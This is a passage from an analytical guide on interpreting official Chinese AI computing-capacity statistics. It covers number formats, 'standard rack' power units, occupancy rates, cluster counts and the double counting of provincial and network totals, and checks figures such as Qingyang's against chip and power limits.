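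The same article reports that the eight national computing hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in March 2025, 80.8% of it for AI. That is 174 EFLOPS, nearly twice the 90 reported for the whole country in December, so the hub figure can't be on the old basis. If it is in FP16, the hubs held only 23% of national AI capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the NDA's later statement that the hubs and three other zones hold over 85%. The hub figure may cover only certain clusters.

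An assessor should start any growth calculation for official AI capacity no earlier than March 2025. The break also distorts comparisons with old targets. The plan's target of 35% of 300 EFLOPS is 105 EFLOPS, and the 1,590 EFLOPS that MIIT reported for the end of 2025 looks like 15 times that. Dividing the reported figure by the ratio of 8.3 gives about 190 EFLOPS, which is well over the target but less than double it.

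### Two kinds of "FP32"

An FP32 label doesn't show how a figure was calculated. CAICT describes its estimate of AI capacity as "converted to FP32" (换算为FP32) but doesn't state the conversion factor. Comparison with other series suggests that the factor was much smaller than the one implied by the break in MIIT's series.

CAICT puts China's AI capacity in 2023 at 289 EFLOPS, based on cumulative shipments of 1.14 million AI servers. IDC's figure for the same year was about 417 EFLOPS, since 谷 reports IDC's 725.3 for 2024 as an increase of 74.1%. IDC probably counts in FP16, because its recent figures are close to MIIT's. Doubling CAICT's figure gives about 580 EFLOPS, roughly 1.4 times IDC's, while multiplying it by eight gives more than 2,300, over five times IDC's. CAICT therefore seems to have used a conversion factor near two, perhaps the ratio of the formats' bit lengths.

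HKEX (2026), a prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's site, includes an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan of 526 EFLOPS of AI computing in China in 2024. Frost & Sullivan evidently built on CAICT's series. For 2023, both give 140.4 EFLOPS for general computing, and Frost & Sullivan's 294.5 for AI is the sum of CAICT's 289.4 for AI and 5.1 for supercomputers. The 526 EFLOPS is therefore probably also "converted to FP32" and includes supercomputers. It is lower than IDC's estimate of 725 EFLOPS, but in FP16 it would be higher.

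MIIT's figure of 90 EFLOPS for AI capacity at the end of 2024 and Frost & Sullivan's figure of 526 EFLOPS both appear to be in FP32. They differ almost sixfold, while the two sources' figures for other computing, 190 and 170 EFLOPS, nearly agree. MIIT may have missed some AI servers that were shipped, which would explain part of the gap, but different conversion factors are the simpler explanation for a gap confined to AI. Either way, no single multiplier converts every Chinese FP32 figure to FP16.

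### Labels lost on the way into English

MIIT's officials have sometimes stated the number format, but journalists and translators have then left it out. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), published by Xinhua's Chinese service, gave the June 2026 total as "2185EFLOPS（FP16）", while Xinhua's English item of the same day gave 2,185 EFLOPS without a format. In April, ET Net quoted the vice-minister's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with "(FP16)" after it, but the English version in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph omitted the label.

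The English item on the June figure also translates 上架率, the share of racks in use, imprecisely as "overall utilization rate". The 71.4% it gives for computing facilities therefore doesn't measure how busy the chips are.

Chinese-language sources can also be unreliable. 新快报's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS 同比增长177％* (2026), a newspaper version of the Xinhua report, omits the number format and explains the figure as 2,185 "百亿" (10^10) operations a second. The correct term is 百亿亿 (10^18). Taken literally, the newspaper's explanation puts China's capacity at about 22 TFLOPS, roughly the ordinary FP32 speed of one A100.

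Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) does not give the number format for the September total, even in Chinese. An assessor can still recover it from the growth rate, which implies a total of 1,054 EFLOPS for September 2025. That total falls between the FP16 figures for June and December 2025, and would have been far lower on the old FP32 basis.

Local plans sometimes label each type of computing separately. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City sets target to take lead in computing power* (2023) reports targets for 2025 of 14 EFLOPS of general computing in FP32 and 25 EFLOPS of AI computing. The Chinese plan gives the AI target in FP16 and adds 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing in FP64. The sum of the three targets, 41 EFLOPS, is meaningless because their formats differ. Converted with the ratio of 8.3 from the official series, Shenzhen's AI target is about 3% of the national target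 of 105 EFLOPS. Without the conversion, the city would wrongly appear to have planned for a quarter of China's AI capacity.

### The claim of a 6,000-fold "dark pool"

The South China Morning Post also compared figures in different formats in April 2026, when it set MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS against China's Top500 machines. The syndicated version, The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, acknowledges that the two numbers are "not directly comparable" and that China's figure uses a format designed for AI. It doesn't name the format, although ET Net had printed it on the day of the announcement.

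The 1,882 EFLOPS figure adds up the advertised FP16 speeds of all the AI chips that officials counted. The Top500 figure, about 0.3 EFLOPS, adds up measured FP64 speeds, each from one machine solving one large set of equations, and covers only machines whose owners chose to submit them. The 6,000-fold gap can be explained without a secret reserve of computers. Much of it comes from the difference in number format, some from the difference between peak and measured speed, and the rest from AI clusters that nobody would enter in a ranking of scientific computers. The headline is also wrong to call the Top500 figure one of the "current estimates", since the Top500 has never been an estimate of China's AI capacity.

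LineShine shows the first two effects on one machine. Its theoretical peak is 11 EFLOPS in FP16 and 2.7 EFLOPS in FP64, and Dongarra reports measured performance of 2.198 EFLOPS on the Top500's FP64 test. MIIT's method would use the FP16 peak, which is five times the Top500 figure. The gap is wider for AI chips, which have much less FP64 hardware for their size.

According to The Star, adjusting to the Top500's standard would reduce the 1,882 EFLOPS to between 120 and 230. The article doesn't explain the calculation, but the implied divisors are about 16 and 8. The chip table allows a test:

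| Chip | FP16 speed ÷ best FP64 speed | 1,882 EFLOPS of these chips, in FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 118 EFLOPS |
| H100 | 15 | 127 EFLOPS |
| H20 | 148 | 13 EFLOPS |
| Ascend 910B or 910C | little or no FP64 | close to zero |

The article's lower figure would be about right if every AI chip in China were an A100 or H100 and ran FP64 on its matrix units. No chip in the table comes near the higher figure. China has large numbers of H20s and Ascends, so its true FP64 capacity must be well below 120 EFLOPS. For example, if H100s, H20s and Ascends each supplied a third of the 1,882 EFLOPS, their combined FP64 peak would be about 47 EFLOPS, nearly all of it from the H100s. The leading machines that Dongarra compares reach 65% to 81% of their peak on the Top500 test. At that rate, these chips would achieve 30 to 38 EFLOPS.

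Even the adjusted figure is about a hundred times the capacity of the Chinese machines then in the ranking, so the article was right that a large gap remains. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which systems owners submit to the ranking. The article put China's fastest listed system below 0.1 EFLOPS. LineShine alone has since added 2.2 EFLOPS to China's listed total of roughly 0.3. Repeating the comparison with MIIT's September total gives a ratio of about 1,000 instead of 6,000, even though AI capacity has since grown by more than a third.

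### Testing the candidates

To find a missing format, an assessor should first look for the Chinese original, preferably a transcript or a news-agency report from the day of the announcement, and search it for "FP16", "FP32", 半精度 (half precision) or 单精度 (single precision). If the original has no label, an earlier or later figure in the same series may have one, and a growth rate can show whether the two figures were calculated on the same basis. Matching an author's past values to a series can show which one the author used, as with Frost & Sullivan.

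If the text still leaves several possibilities, the assessor converts the total into chips under each of them and discards the impossible ones. For the 1,882 EFLOPS of March 2026 the results are:

| Assumed format | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| FP8, dense, or FP16, sparse | 0.95 million |
| FP16, dense | 1.9 million |
| FP32, ordinary | 28 million |

Ordinary FP32 can be ruled out because it would imply the equivalent of 28 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that only about 20 million chips had shipped worldwide by late 2025, many of them weaker than an H100. The test would have identified the correct format even if every news report had omitted it.

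A reading can also be implausible because it implies too few chips. Read as dense FP16, the 90 EFLOPS of December 2024 would equal 91,000 H100s or 288,000 A100s. CAICT counts 1.14 million AI servers shipped in China in the six years to 2023, and most such servers hold several chips. One A100 for every four servers is implausibly few, which supports the FP32 reading.

Chip counts are much less useful for telling dense from sparse figures, or FP16 from FP8, because these differ only by a factor of two. MIIT's label doesn't show whether a figure is sparse, since an owner who copies a sparse FP16 speed from a data sheet can truthfully call it FP16. Figures for individual projects are ambiguous in the same way. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that China Telecom added 300 AI servers to its centre in Wuhan and gained 2 EFLOPS. If each server holds eight chips, that is 833 TFLOPS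 per chip. This could be the dense FP16 speed of a chip slightly faster than the 910C, but it could equally be the 8-bit or sparse FP16 speed of a chip half as fast.

The uncertainty will probably grow as more Chinese chips support FP8. In August 2025 the AI company DeepSeek wrote that the FP8 variant in its V3.1 model was meant for the coming generation of domestic chips, according to People's Daily. Owners of such chips have an incentive to report the higher FP8 number, and MIIT's announcements don't show whether the ministry converts it to FP16. If a quarter of the 2,592 EFLOPS reported for September 2026 came from FP8 or sparse figures, the total in dense FP16 would be 2,592 × (1 − 0.25 ÷ 2) = 2,268 EFLOPS. If all of it did, the total would be 1,296 EFLOPS.

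## Converting standard racks into power and chips

Some Chinese announcements give the number of server racks but no performance figure, while national agencies often publish both. The "standard rack" (标准机架) in these statistics is a unit of electrical power. MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a handbook for data centre energy inspections, defines it as a conversion unit equal to 2.5 kW, following a 2013 guideline.

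On the handbook's reporting form, owners enter the number of physical cabinets, the cabinets' total design power and the equivalent in standard racks:

standard racks = total design power of the installed cabinets ÷ 2.5 kW

A hall with 100 cabinets of 10 kW each therefore counts as 400 standard racks, or 1 MW. The count uses design power, which is what a cabinet can supply, so an empty cabinet counts as much as a full one.

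The standard rack suits officials who allocate land, grid connections and energy quotas, because they have to decide before anyone has chosen the servers. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021) set out a plan to support about 30,000 standard racks of new data centres in the city's first batch for 2021, with at least 3,000 per project in principle. Energy inspectors also use rack counts to decide which sites to visit.

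The national definition of a standard rack is 2.5 kW, but Shanghai's notice defines it as 6 kW. The notice's 30,000 racks therefore come to 180 MW, while the national definition would give 75 MW. The city's 2026 inspection plan, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), covers computing facilities above 800 standard racks, which could mean 2 MW or 4.8 MW depending on the definition. National totals are probably safer to convert because MIIT's form uses 2.5 kW, but an assessor should look for a local definition before converting a city's figure.

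### The national totals

CAICT counted over 5.2 million standard racks in 2021, when China had nearly 20 AI computing centres in operation. MIIT reported 10.85 million for June 2025 (Huanqiu), and the NDA reported 13.73 million for the end of that year (Global Times, 2026). China News Service (2026) gives MIIT's total for March 2026. The newest total appears to be 15.56 million for June 2026, from CCTV News' *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026) reports MIIT's September results, which update the EFLOPS figure but not the rack total.

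| Date | Standard racks (million) | Nominal power at 2.5 kW (GW) | AI capacity (EFLOPS, FP16) | PFLOPS per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.2 | 13.0 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 10.85 | 27.1 | 788 | 0.07 |
| December 2025 | 13.73 | 34.3 | 1,590 | 0.12 |
| March 2026 | 14.45 | 36.1 | 1,882 | 0.13 |
| June 2026 | 15.56 | 38.9 | 2,185 | 0.14 |

In the year to June 2026, the number of racks grew by 43% and AI capacity by 177%. Both grew faster in the second half of 2025 than in the following six months, with racks increasing by 2.88 million and then by 1.83 million. A rush to finish projects before the end of the five-year plan would explain this pattern, as would a wider count. The December rack figure also comes from a different agency.

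MIIT counts 在用算力中心标准机架, which most naturally means standard racks in operating computing centres. The count may therefore include empty racks.

### From racks to chips

To get from a rack total to AI capacity, an assessor has to supply at least one missing number at every step:

| Step | Calculation for the end of 2025 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Racks to nominal power | 13.73 million × 2.5 kW = 34.3 GW | Whether all owners converted at 2.5 kW |
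| Nominal power to occupied cabinets | 34.3 GW × 71.4% = 24.5 GW | The occupancy rate on that date (71.4% is for June 2026) |
| Occupied cabinets to AI servers | 24.5 GW × AI share | The AI share |
| AI servers to chips | Power ÷ power per chip | The chip model, and how much of the cabinets' rated power the servers need |
| Chips to EFLOPS | Chips × peak speed | The chip model and number format |

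The result ranges from about 500 EFLOPS, if AI servers take up 10% of the occupied power and all use Nvidia's H20, to about 7,600 EFLOPS, if they take up 40% and all use the H100. The NDA's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS falls within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any other plausible figure would too.

Sales figures aren't enough to determine the AI share. *靠智能算力趕超！報告稱大陸算力規模位世界第二 全球佔比兩成* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, cites an industry report that counted 761,000 AI servers sold in China in 2025 for 253 billion yuan. If each needed 10 kW, they would fill 3 million standard racks. But the average price was only about 330,000 yuan, and a server with eight H100s costs several times that. Many of the servers must therefore have had few chips or cheap ones, and needed much less than 10 kW.

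The standard rack covers only the power supplied to the cabinets, so an assessor converting racks into chips should not subtract power for cooling. An assessor who starts from a site's grid connection has to divide its capacity by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, before estimating chips. MIIT gave an average PUE of 1.42 for June 2025. At that ratio, 34.3 GW of fully loaded racks would need about 49 GW from the grid.

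### How many racks modern equipment fills

The H100's rated power is 700 W. Multiplying by Epoch AI's factor of 1.82 to account for the rest of the server gives 1.27 kW per chip, or 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server, which matches Nvidia's stated maximum for its DGX H100 server. Pilz and colleagues use a factor of 2.03, which gives 11.4 kW per server. One eight-chip server therefore uses as much power as four or five standard racks, although several servers can fit in one physical cabinet.

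Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 chips of the newer Blackwell generation in one cabinet. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, also sold as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, spreads 384 Ascend 910C chips over 16 cabinets. The power figures for both systems are commonly cited estimates.

| Equipment | Power | Standard racks | PFLOPS, dense FP16 | PFLOPS per standard rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 10.2 kW | 4 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
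| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | about 130 kW | 52 | 180 | 3.5 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | about 560 kW | 224 | 300 | 1.3 |

Not every standard rack could house such equipment. Huawei's *AIDC机房参考设计白皮书*, a design guide for AI data centres, describes the rapid rise in power per cabinet as a disruptive challenge for power supply and cooling. An older hall may have 52 spare standard racks and still be unable to run one NVL72, because its power is divided among many cabinets that each supply too little.

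### Fitting 1,590 EFLOPS into the racks

The calculation is more useful in the other direction, starting from the AI capacity and asking how many racks it needs. If H100s supplied all of the 1,590 EFLOPS reported for the end of 2025:

1,590 × 10^18 FLOPS ÷ (989 × 10^12 FLOPS) ≈ 1.61 million chips

1.61 million × 1.27 kW ≈ 2.05 GW

2.05 GW ÷ 2.5 kW ≈ 820,000 standard racks

That is 6% of the national total of 13.73 million. Other chips give very different shares:

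| All 1,590 EFLOPS from | Power (GW) | Standard racks (million) | Share of national racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1.1 | 0.46 | 3% |
| H100 | 2.05 | 0.82 | 6% |
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 9% |
| H20 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 23% |
| A chip with 30% of the H100's speed per watt | 6.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| A chip with 10% of the H100's speed per watt | 20.5 | 8.2 | 60% |

The H20 row assumes a rated power of 400 W and the H100's server factor. The last two rows use a Goldman Sachs estimate, reported in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), that Chinese chips deliver only 10–30% as much computing per watt as imported ones. The article doesn't name the imported chips, so the rows assume they are H100s. Based on advertised peak speed, the 910C's computing per watt is above that range, at about 70% of the H100's and 40% of the NVL72's. Goldman may be referring to weaker Chinese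 chips or to useful output, since the article also puts the daily token output of 910B and 910C servers at a sixth to a third of that of Nvidia's H800.

The same AI capacity could therefore occupy 3% of the country's racks or more than half of them. The national rack total sets an upper limit on capacity, but it is too high to be very useful. Filling all 13.73 million racks with H100s would take about 27 million chips and provide some 26,600 EFLOPS, 17 times the official figure. Epoch AI estimates that only about 20 million AI chips had been shipped worldwide by late 2025.

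Chips are also scarcer than the space for them. In July 2026 Goldman reported that Chinese customers were moving into new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because domestic and imported chips were both in short supply. The number of racks can therefore rise well before AI capacity does.

### Testing a local claim

The upper limit is more useful for a single place, especially one that specialises in AI. CCTV News reports that the data-centre cluster at Qingyang, in Gansu province, has over 110,000 standard racks in operation and 306 EFLOPS of computing capacity, nearly all of it for AI. Shanxi province had 514,000 racks in June 2025 but only 32 EFLOPS of AI capacity, according to Huanqiu.

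| Place | Standard racks | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | PFLOPS per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanxi, June 2025 | 514,000 | 32 | 0.06 |
| Qingyang, October 2026 | over 110,000 | about 306 | 2.8 |

Qingyang reports 45 times as much AI capacity per rack as Shanxi. Applying Shanxi's ratio to Qingyang's racks would give an estimate of about 7 EFLOPS.

Shanxi's figures are easy to reconcile. H100s would need only about 3% of the province's racks to supply 32 EFLOPS, and ordinary servers or empty cabinets could account for the rest. Qingyang's figures are harder to explain, because 2.8 PFLOPS per rack is more than either the H100 or the 910C achieves in dense FP16. Supplying 306 EFLOPS would take about 158,000 racks of H100s or 228,000 racks of CloudMatrix systems. The computing equipment of xAI's Colossus is equivalent to 102,000 to 114,000 standard racks, depending on the server factor. Qingyang reports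 about 50% more capacity than Colossus's 200 EFLOPS on roughly the same power.

Blackwell systems would fit, but US export controls make it unlikely that they supply most of the cluster. More likely, the two figures count different things. The capacity may be in FP8 or sparse FP16, which would double it for the same hardware, or it may include machines not yet installed. The rack count may also be older than the capacity figure, or it may count physical cabinets rather than 2.5 kW standard racks. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but the mismatch means an assessor shouldn't enter 306 EFLOPS of dense FP16 for Qingyang without further evidence.

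### Occupancy and use

The 71.4% figure for June 2026 is a rack occupancy rate (上架率 in the Chinese report by 周 and 唐), although Xinhua's English report calls it a utilization rate. The mistranslation is understandable, because the Beijing government's glossary lists 上架率 as another name for a data centre's "utilisation rate" (利用率), which it defines as racks in use divided by total racks.

MIIT's handbook defines the rate most exactly, as the share of installed cabinets that are occupied. A cabinet counts as occupied if its owner has fully used its equipment space and the equipment is switched on and running. A server that is switched on but idle counts the same as one at full load.

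The occupancy rate usually given for 2021 is about 55%. If both rates apply to the standard-rack totals, occupied racks rose from about 2.9 million in 2021 to 11.1 million in June 2026, while empty racks rose from 2.3 million to 4.5 million. The empty racks in June 2026 would have a nominal power of 11 GW, about four times what H100s would need to supply all 2,185 EFLOPS.

This estimate is rough because the handbook calculates occupancy from physical cabinets, while a standard rack is a unit of power. Suppose a site has 100 full cabinets of 5 kW each and 100 empty ones of 40 kW each. Its occupancy is 50% by cabinet but only 11% by power. New AI halls have the highest-power cabinets, so if many of those still have no chips, the national rate could be well above occupancy by power.

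Local governments have reasons to want a high rate. The central government's action plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), set a national target of at least 60% by the end of 2025 and generally bars cities from planning new large data centres if those open for a year or more are less than half occupied. The national rate has since passed the target, but UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports CAICT's finding that only seven provinces exceed 75%.

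The official scoring system for selecting national green data centres, the *2025年度国家绿色数据中心评价指标体系*, scores rack occupancy and the load on computing equipment separately, with occupancy worth 4 points out of 100 and load worth 3. CAICT wrote in November 2025 that load varied widely among AI computing centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned platforms in particular needed to deliver more value.

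Evidence on how busy the chips are is mostly anecdotal. In *织就算力一张网* (2026), a newspaper feature, an executive of the server maker Sugon says better scheduling raised resource use across a national supercomputing network from under 50% to full load. Sugon has an interest in the claim, and "full load" may be a peak rather than an average. Even a fully booked cluster loses time to communication between chips and to recovery from faults. Wang Yue of CAICT says identical hardware can yield markedly different amounts of useful computing depending on how well its operators run it.

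Empty racks contain no chips, so they presumably add nothing to the official EFLOPS total, and an assessor should not multiply that total by the 71.4% occupancy rate. To estimate useful computing, an assessor would need to know what share of the time the installed chips run jobs and how fast they run them, which the occupancy rate does not measure.

### Racks and megawatts

American companies usually give the size of an AI data centre in megawatts. Standard racks also measure power, with 400 racks equal to 1 MW, so a megawatt figure alone gives no more information about the chips. Megawatt figures are often more useful because they describe a single campus built for AI, and the owner may have announced which chips it uses. China's national rack total also includes data centres for banking, web hosting and government records.

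A figure in megawatts may cover only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling, an ambiguity that standard racks avoid. One gigawatt can run about 790,000 H100s if it all goes to the equipment, but only about 590,000 if it has to supply the whole site at a PUE of 1.34, the average the NDA gives for China's ultra-large facilities. The difference is smaller at more efficient sites. An announcement may also refer to the grid connection or to the planned final size, which can be much larger than what is running.

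Chinese AI campuses have also begun to state their capacity in gigawatts, which can refer to either the computing equipment or the whole site. Global Times gives the Envision campus's planned capacity as 2 GW. That equals 800,000 standard racks if it refers to computing equipment, but about 600,000 if it refers to the whole site at a PUE of 1.34.

A count in gigawatts also offers a rough check on the national rack total. UDN reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks over 1,000 facilities belonging to more than 60 operators, puts China's delivered data-centre capacity at over 24 GW. The official racks of June 2026 have a nominal power of 38.9 GW. The gap is even wider if SemiAnalysis counts the load of the whole site, which the article doesn't specify. The official count probably includes many small or private server rooms that SemiAnalysis doesn't track, and few of those are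 likely to hold many AI chips.

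## Breaking down totals reported for a zone, province or network

An assessor who knows the number format behind a provincial total still doesn't know how many sites share it. This matters most for training. When thousands of chips train one model, each works on part of the data, and at every step the chips have to combine their results before they can go on. For a model with a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format, that means exchanging at least 16 trillion bits. Over one 400-gigabit channel, the type used on the backbone between Hohhot and Beijing, this would take 40 seconds:

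1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ (4 × 10^11 bits per second) = 40 seconds

Inside a cluster of H100s, each chip usually has its own 400-gigabit port, so 10,000 chips have 10,000 such connections.

China Mobile's centre in Hohhot has about 20,000 cards. Economic Information Daily's *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”* (2026) reports that one failed card or one delayed transfer can ruin a whole training run there. The operator claims that adding cards increases speed at over 90% of the ideal rate, and that the centre's longest uninterrupted run lasted 22 days.

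Even chips in one place can't always be used together. Li Bin, chief designer of the 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou, told 中国证券报 (2026) that no large model could yet use 100,000 cards, though customers had completed full pretraining runs on about 10,000. Distance is also becoming less of an obstacle. In another interview with 中国证券报 (2026), the computing executive Fang Lei says that fast dedicated links, now much cheaper to rent, let a model developer use capacity at two locations together. Fang sells computing services and gives no example of a training run. Location matters much less for inference because a few chips can answer each request.

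### Eight hubs and ten "clusters"

China's regional figures follow a national plan called "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), which moves computing work from the crowded east to western regions with spare land and cheap renewable power. In February 2022, according to UDN, several ministries launched eight national computing hubs and planned ten data-centre clusters within them:

| Hub | Data-centre clusters |
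|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone near Shanghai; Wuhu |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The word "cluster" (集群) has two meanings in Chinese announcements. A data-centre cluster (数据中心集群) is a planning area where many companies can build. A 万卡智算集群 is a set of at least 10,000 AI chips that are supposed to work as one machine. A planning area can contain several of these chip clusters, or none. The initial area of the Horinger data-centre cluster includes land in Hohhot and Ulanqab, two cities more than 100 km apart.

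The NDA's statement that the hubs and three other zones hold over 85% of national capacity is therefore of little use for estimating capacity at individual sites. On its July 2026 total of 2,450 EFLOPS, 85% is about 2,080 EFLOPS. The news reports don't make clear whether "hubs" means whole regions or only the ten clusters. The eight hub regions cover 14 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level areas, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, so capacity is much more concentrated if the figure refers only to the clusters.

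### What Qingyang reports

Qingyang, in Gansu, publishes its total unusually often. Gansu Daily's *从“新赛道”跃向“主赛道”* (2026), an article from 6 December, gives the year-end figures and the latest total. 安's *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破18万P* (2026) gives the mid-2026 figure, Gansu Daily's *庆阳智算规模再攀新高* (2026) gives the August figure, and 安's *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破30万P* (2026) gives the October figure.

| Date | Reported capacity (P) | EFLOPS |
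|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 5,000 | 5 |
| End of 2024 | 51,000 | 51 |
| End of 2025 | 114,000 | 114 |
| Mid-2026 | 185,500 | 185.5 |
| August 2026 | 215,000 | 215 |
| 20 October 2026 | 306,000 | 306 |
| 6 December 2026 | over 330,000 | over 330 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | over 400,000 | over 400 |

The December article adds that the cluster has 11 completed data-centre buildings, that nearly all of its capacity is for AI, and that it accounts for about 98% of Gansu's total. It leaves out:

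- the chip models and the number of cards
- the number format, and whether the speeds are dense or sparse
- the capacity of each building and each operator
- whether any of the buildings share a high-speed network
- the power supply of each site

Qingyang's 51 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 is probably an FP16 figure. It would be more than half of the 90 EFLOPS that MIIT then reported for the whole country, probably in FP32. It is 7% of the national FP16 figure for March 2025, which is a more believable share.

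安's August report names several companies with projects in Qingyang, including China Telecom, China Mobile and the data-centre operators VNET and Chindata, but doesn't divide the capacity among them. If the 330 EFLOPS were spread evenly, each building would have 30 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s or 94,000 chips of 0.32 PFLOPS, roughly the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Each building could hold a large training cluster or many smaller systems belonging to different customers.

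The forecast also deserves caution. To get from 330 to 400 EFLOPS in the last 25 days of the year, Qingyang would have to start up the equivalent of about 71,000 H100s. It added only about 24 EFLOPS in the 47 days before the December article.

### Setting bounds

Even without a breakdown, simple division can show what a total allows. The Jiangsu government reports 65.51 EFLOPS of AI capacity in a province with 284 operating data centres. Assuming dense FP16, the two extremes are:

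| Distribution of Jiangsu's AI capacity | H100s per site | Chips of 0.32 PFLOPS per site |
|---|---|---|
| All at one site | 66,200 | 204,700 |
| Equal shares at 284 sites | 233 | 721 |

A single site of the first kind could train a frontier model, while one of the second kind would suit inference or fine-tuning. Jiangsu could have at most six clusters of 10,000 H100s, or 20 clusters of 10,000 slower chips, but the published figures are also consistent with it having none. Many of the 284 centres may have no AI chips.

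The same problem arises with networks. Global Times reported that the NDA's platform monitored 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025. In July 2026, the platform monitored 1,450 EFLOPS. If the number of facilities had not changed, the average would be about 1.3 EFLOPS per facility, or 1,300 H100s. But a few very large centres could account for most of the total, with hundreds of small ones far below the average.

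National counts of large clusters are more useful because they come with a minimum size. The NDA's annual report gives 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards and 1,590 EFLOPS in FP16, both for the end of 2025, as Huanqiu reports. The count for June 2026 is 52, which guarantees 520,000 cards if every cluster meets the definition:

52 × 10,000 × 0.32 PFLOPS ≈ 166 EFLOPS

52 × 10,000 × 0.989 PFLOPS ≈ 514 EFLOPS

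| Chip in every cluster | 42 clusters, end of 2025 | 52 clusters, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (0.148 PFLOPS) | 62 EFLOPS, 4% of total | 77 EFLOPS, 4% of total |
| 0.32 PFLOPS | 134 EFLOPS, 8% | 166 EFLOPS, 8% |
| H100 (0.989 PFLOPS) | 415 EFLOPS, 26% | 514 EFLOPS, 24% |

These are minimums for a given chip, and actual clusters can be much larger. ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that the Zhengzhou system already had 60,000 cards in April. That system alone would raise the June minimum from 520,000 cards to 570,000. By July it had 100,000 cards in one building, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026), but it would still count as one cluster.

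At most, the 52 clusters hold the entire national total of 2,185 EFLOPS, which would average 42 EFLOPS, or about 42,500 H100s, per cluster. The published figures are therefore consistent with the large clusters holding anything from a few percent of China's AI capacity to nearly all of it.

The 52 large clusters are unlikely to total only 166 EFLOPS, the minimum if each had exactly 10,000 chips of 0.32 PFLOPS. The other 2,019 EFLOPS would then have to come from smaller systems. If they used the same chips, that would take more than 630 systems, each below the 10,000-card threshold. Qingyang alone reported 185.5 EFLOPS in mid-2026, which is more than the minimum for all 52 clusters. Most of the large clusters are therefore probably well above the minimum size, use faster chips, or both. The number of clusters doesn't show how big the largest ones are, where they are, which chips they use,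 or how the remaining capacity is divided.

### "Fake" clusters

The minimum also depends on what officials accept as a cluster. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, has described three kinds of "10,000-card cluster" in China, as relayed in ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*:

| Type | Where the cards are | Can they train one model together? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake" (假) | In several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand cards each | No |
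| "Pseudo" (伪) | In one data centre, but divided among separate jobs | Not as they are used |
| "True" (真) | In one data centre, on one high-speed network | Yes |

The owner of a fake cluster has 10,000 cards but no site with a system of that size. A national count that included such clusters would give the correct number of cards but overstate the number of large training sites. ChinaTalk, drawing on Chinese articles from late 2024, attributes fake clusters to companies and local governments that bought chips in the AI boom without the expertise to connect and run them.

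An gives no number for each type. Alibaba Cloud also stands to benefit from the argument, since it competes with privately owned clusters and has urged the government to put more computing capacity into public clouds. But the distinction is sound, and the news reports of the 42 and 52 clusters don't explain how officials checked them.

A pseudo cluster is a smaller problem than a fake cluster for an assessor interested in potential training capacity, because its owner can stop the separate jobs and, if necessary, improve the network. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing the network costs about 10–20% of the whole system's price. The owner of a fake cluster would have to move the chips or train across several sites.

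### Counting a site twice

A province's reported total often includes the totals reported for its cities. Lian reports more than 125,000P of computing capacity in Hohhot, 96% of it for AI, or about 120 EFLOPS. That is part of the 297 EFLOPS of AI capacity that Global Times reports for Inner Mongolia, so adding the two counts Hohhot twice and gives 417 EFLOPS. In Gansu, the same mistake would nearly double the provincial total, because Qingyang accounts for almost all of it.

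Networks cause the same problem. ECNS reports that the national supercomputing network gives access to more than 200,000 GPUs, and mentions the 60,000 cards in Zhengzhou as a node of that network. The 100,000-card system announced in July is at the same node and also from Sugon, so it is probably an expansion of the earlier one. Adding up the three announcements gives 360,000 chips. If the July system includes the earlier 60,000 cards, it added only 40,000, and the network had closer to 240,000.

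A site can also report to more than one platform. The Shanghai Data Bureau wants to connect suppliers to both the city's monitoring platform and one for the Yangtze River Delta. An assessor should assume that platform totals overlap unless the operator publishes a list of the sites counted.

### The single-campus rule

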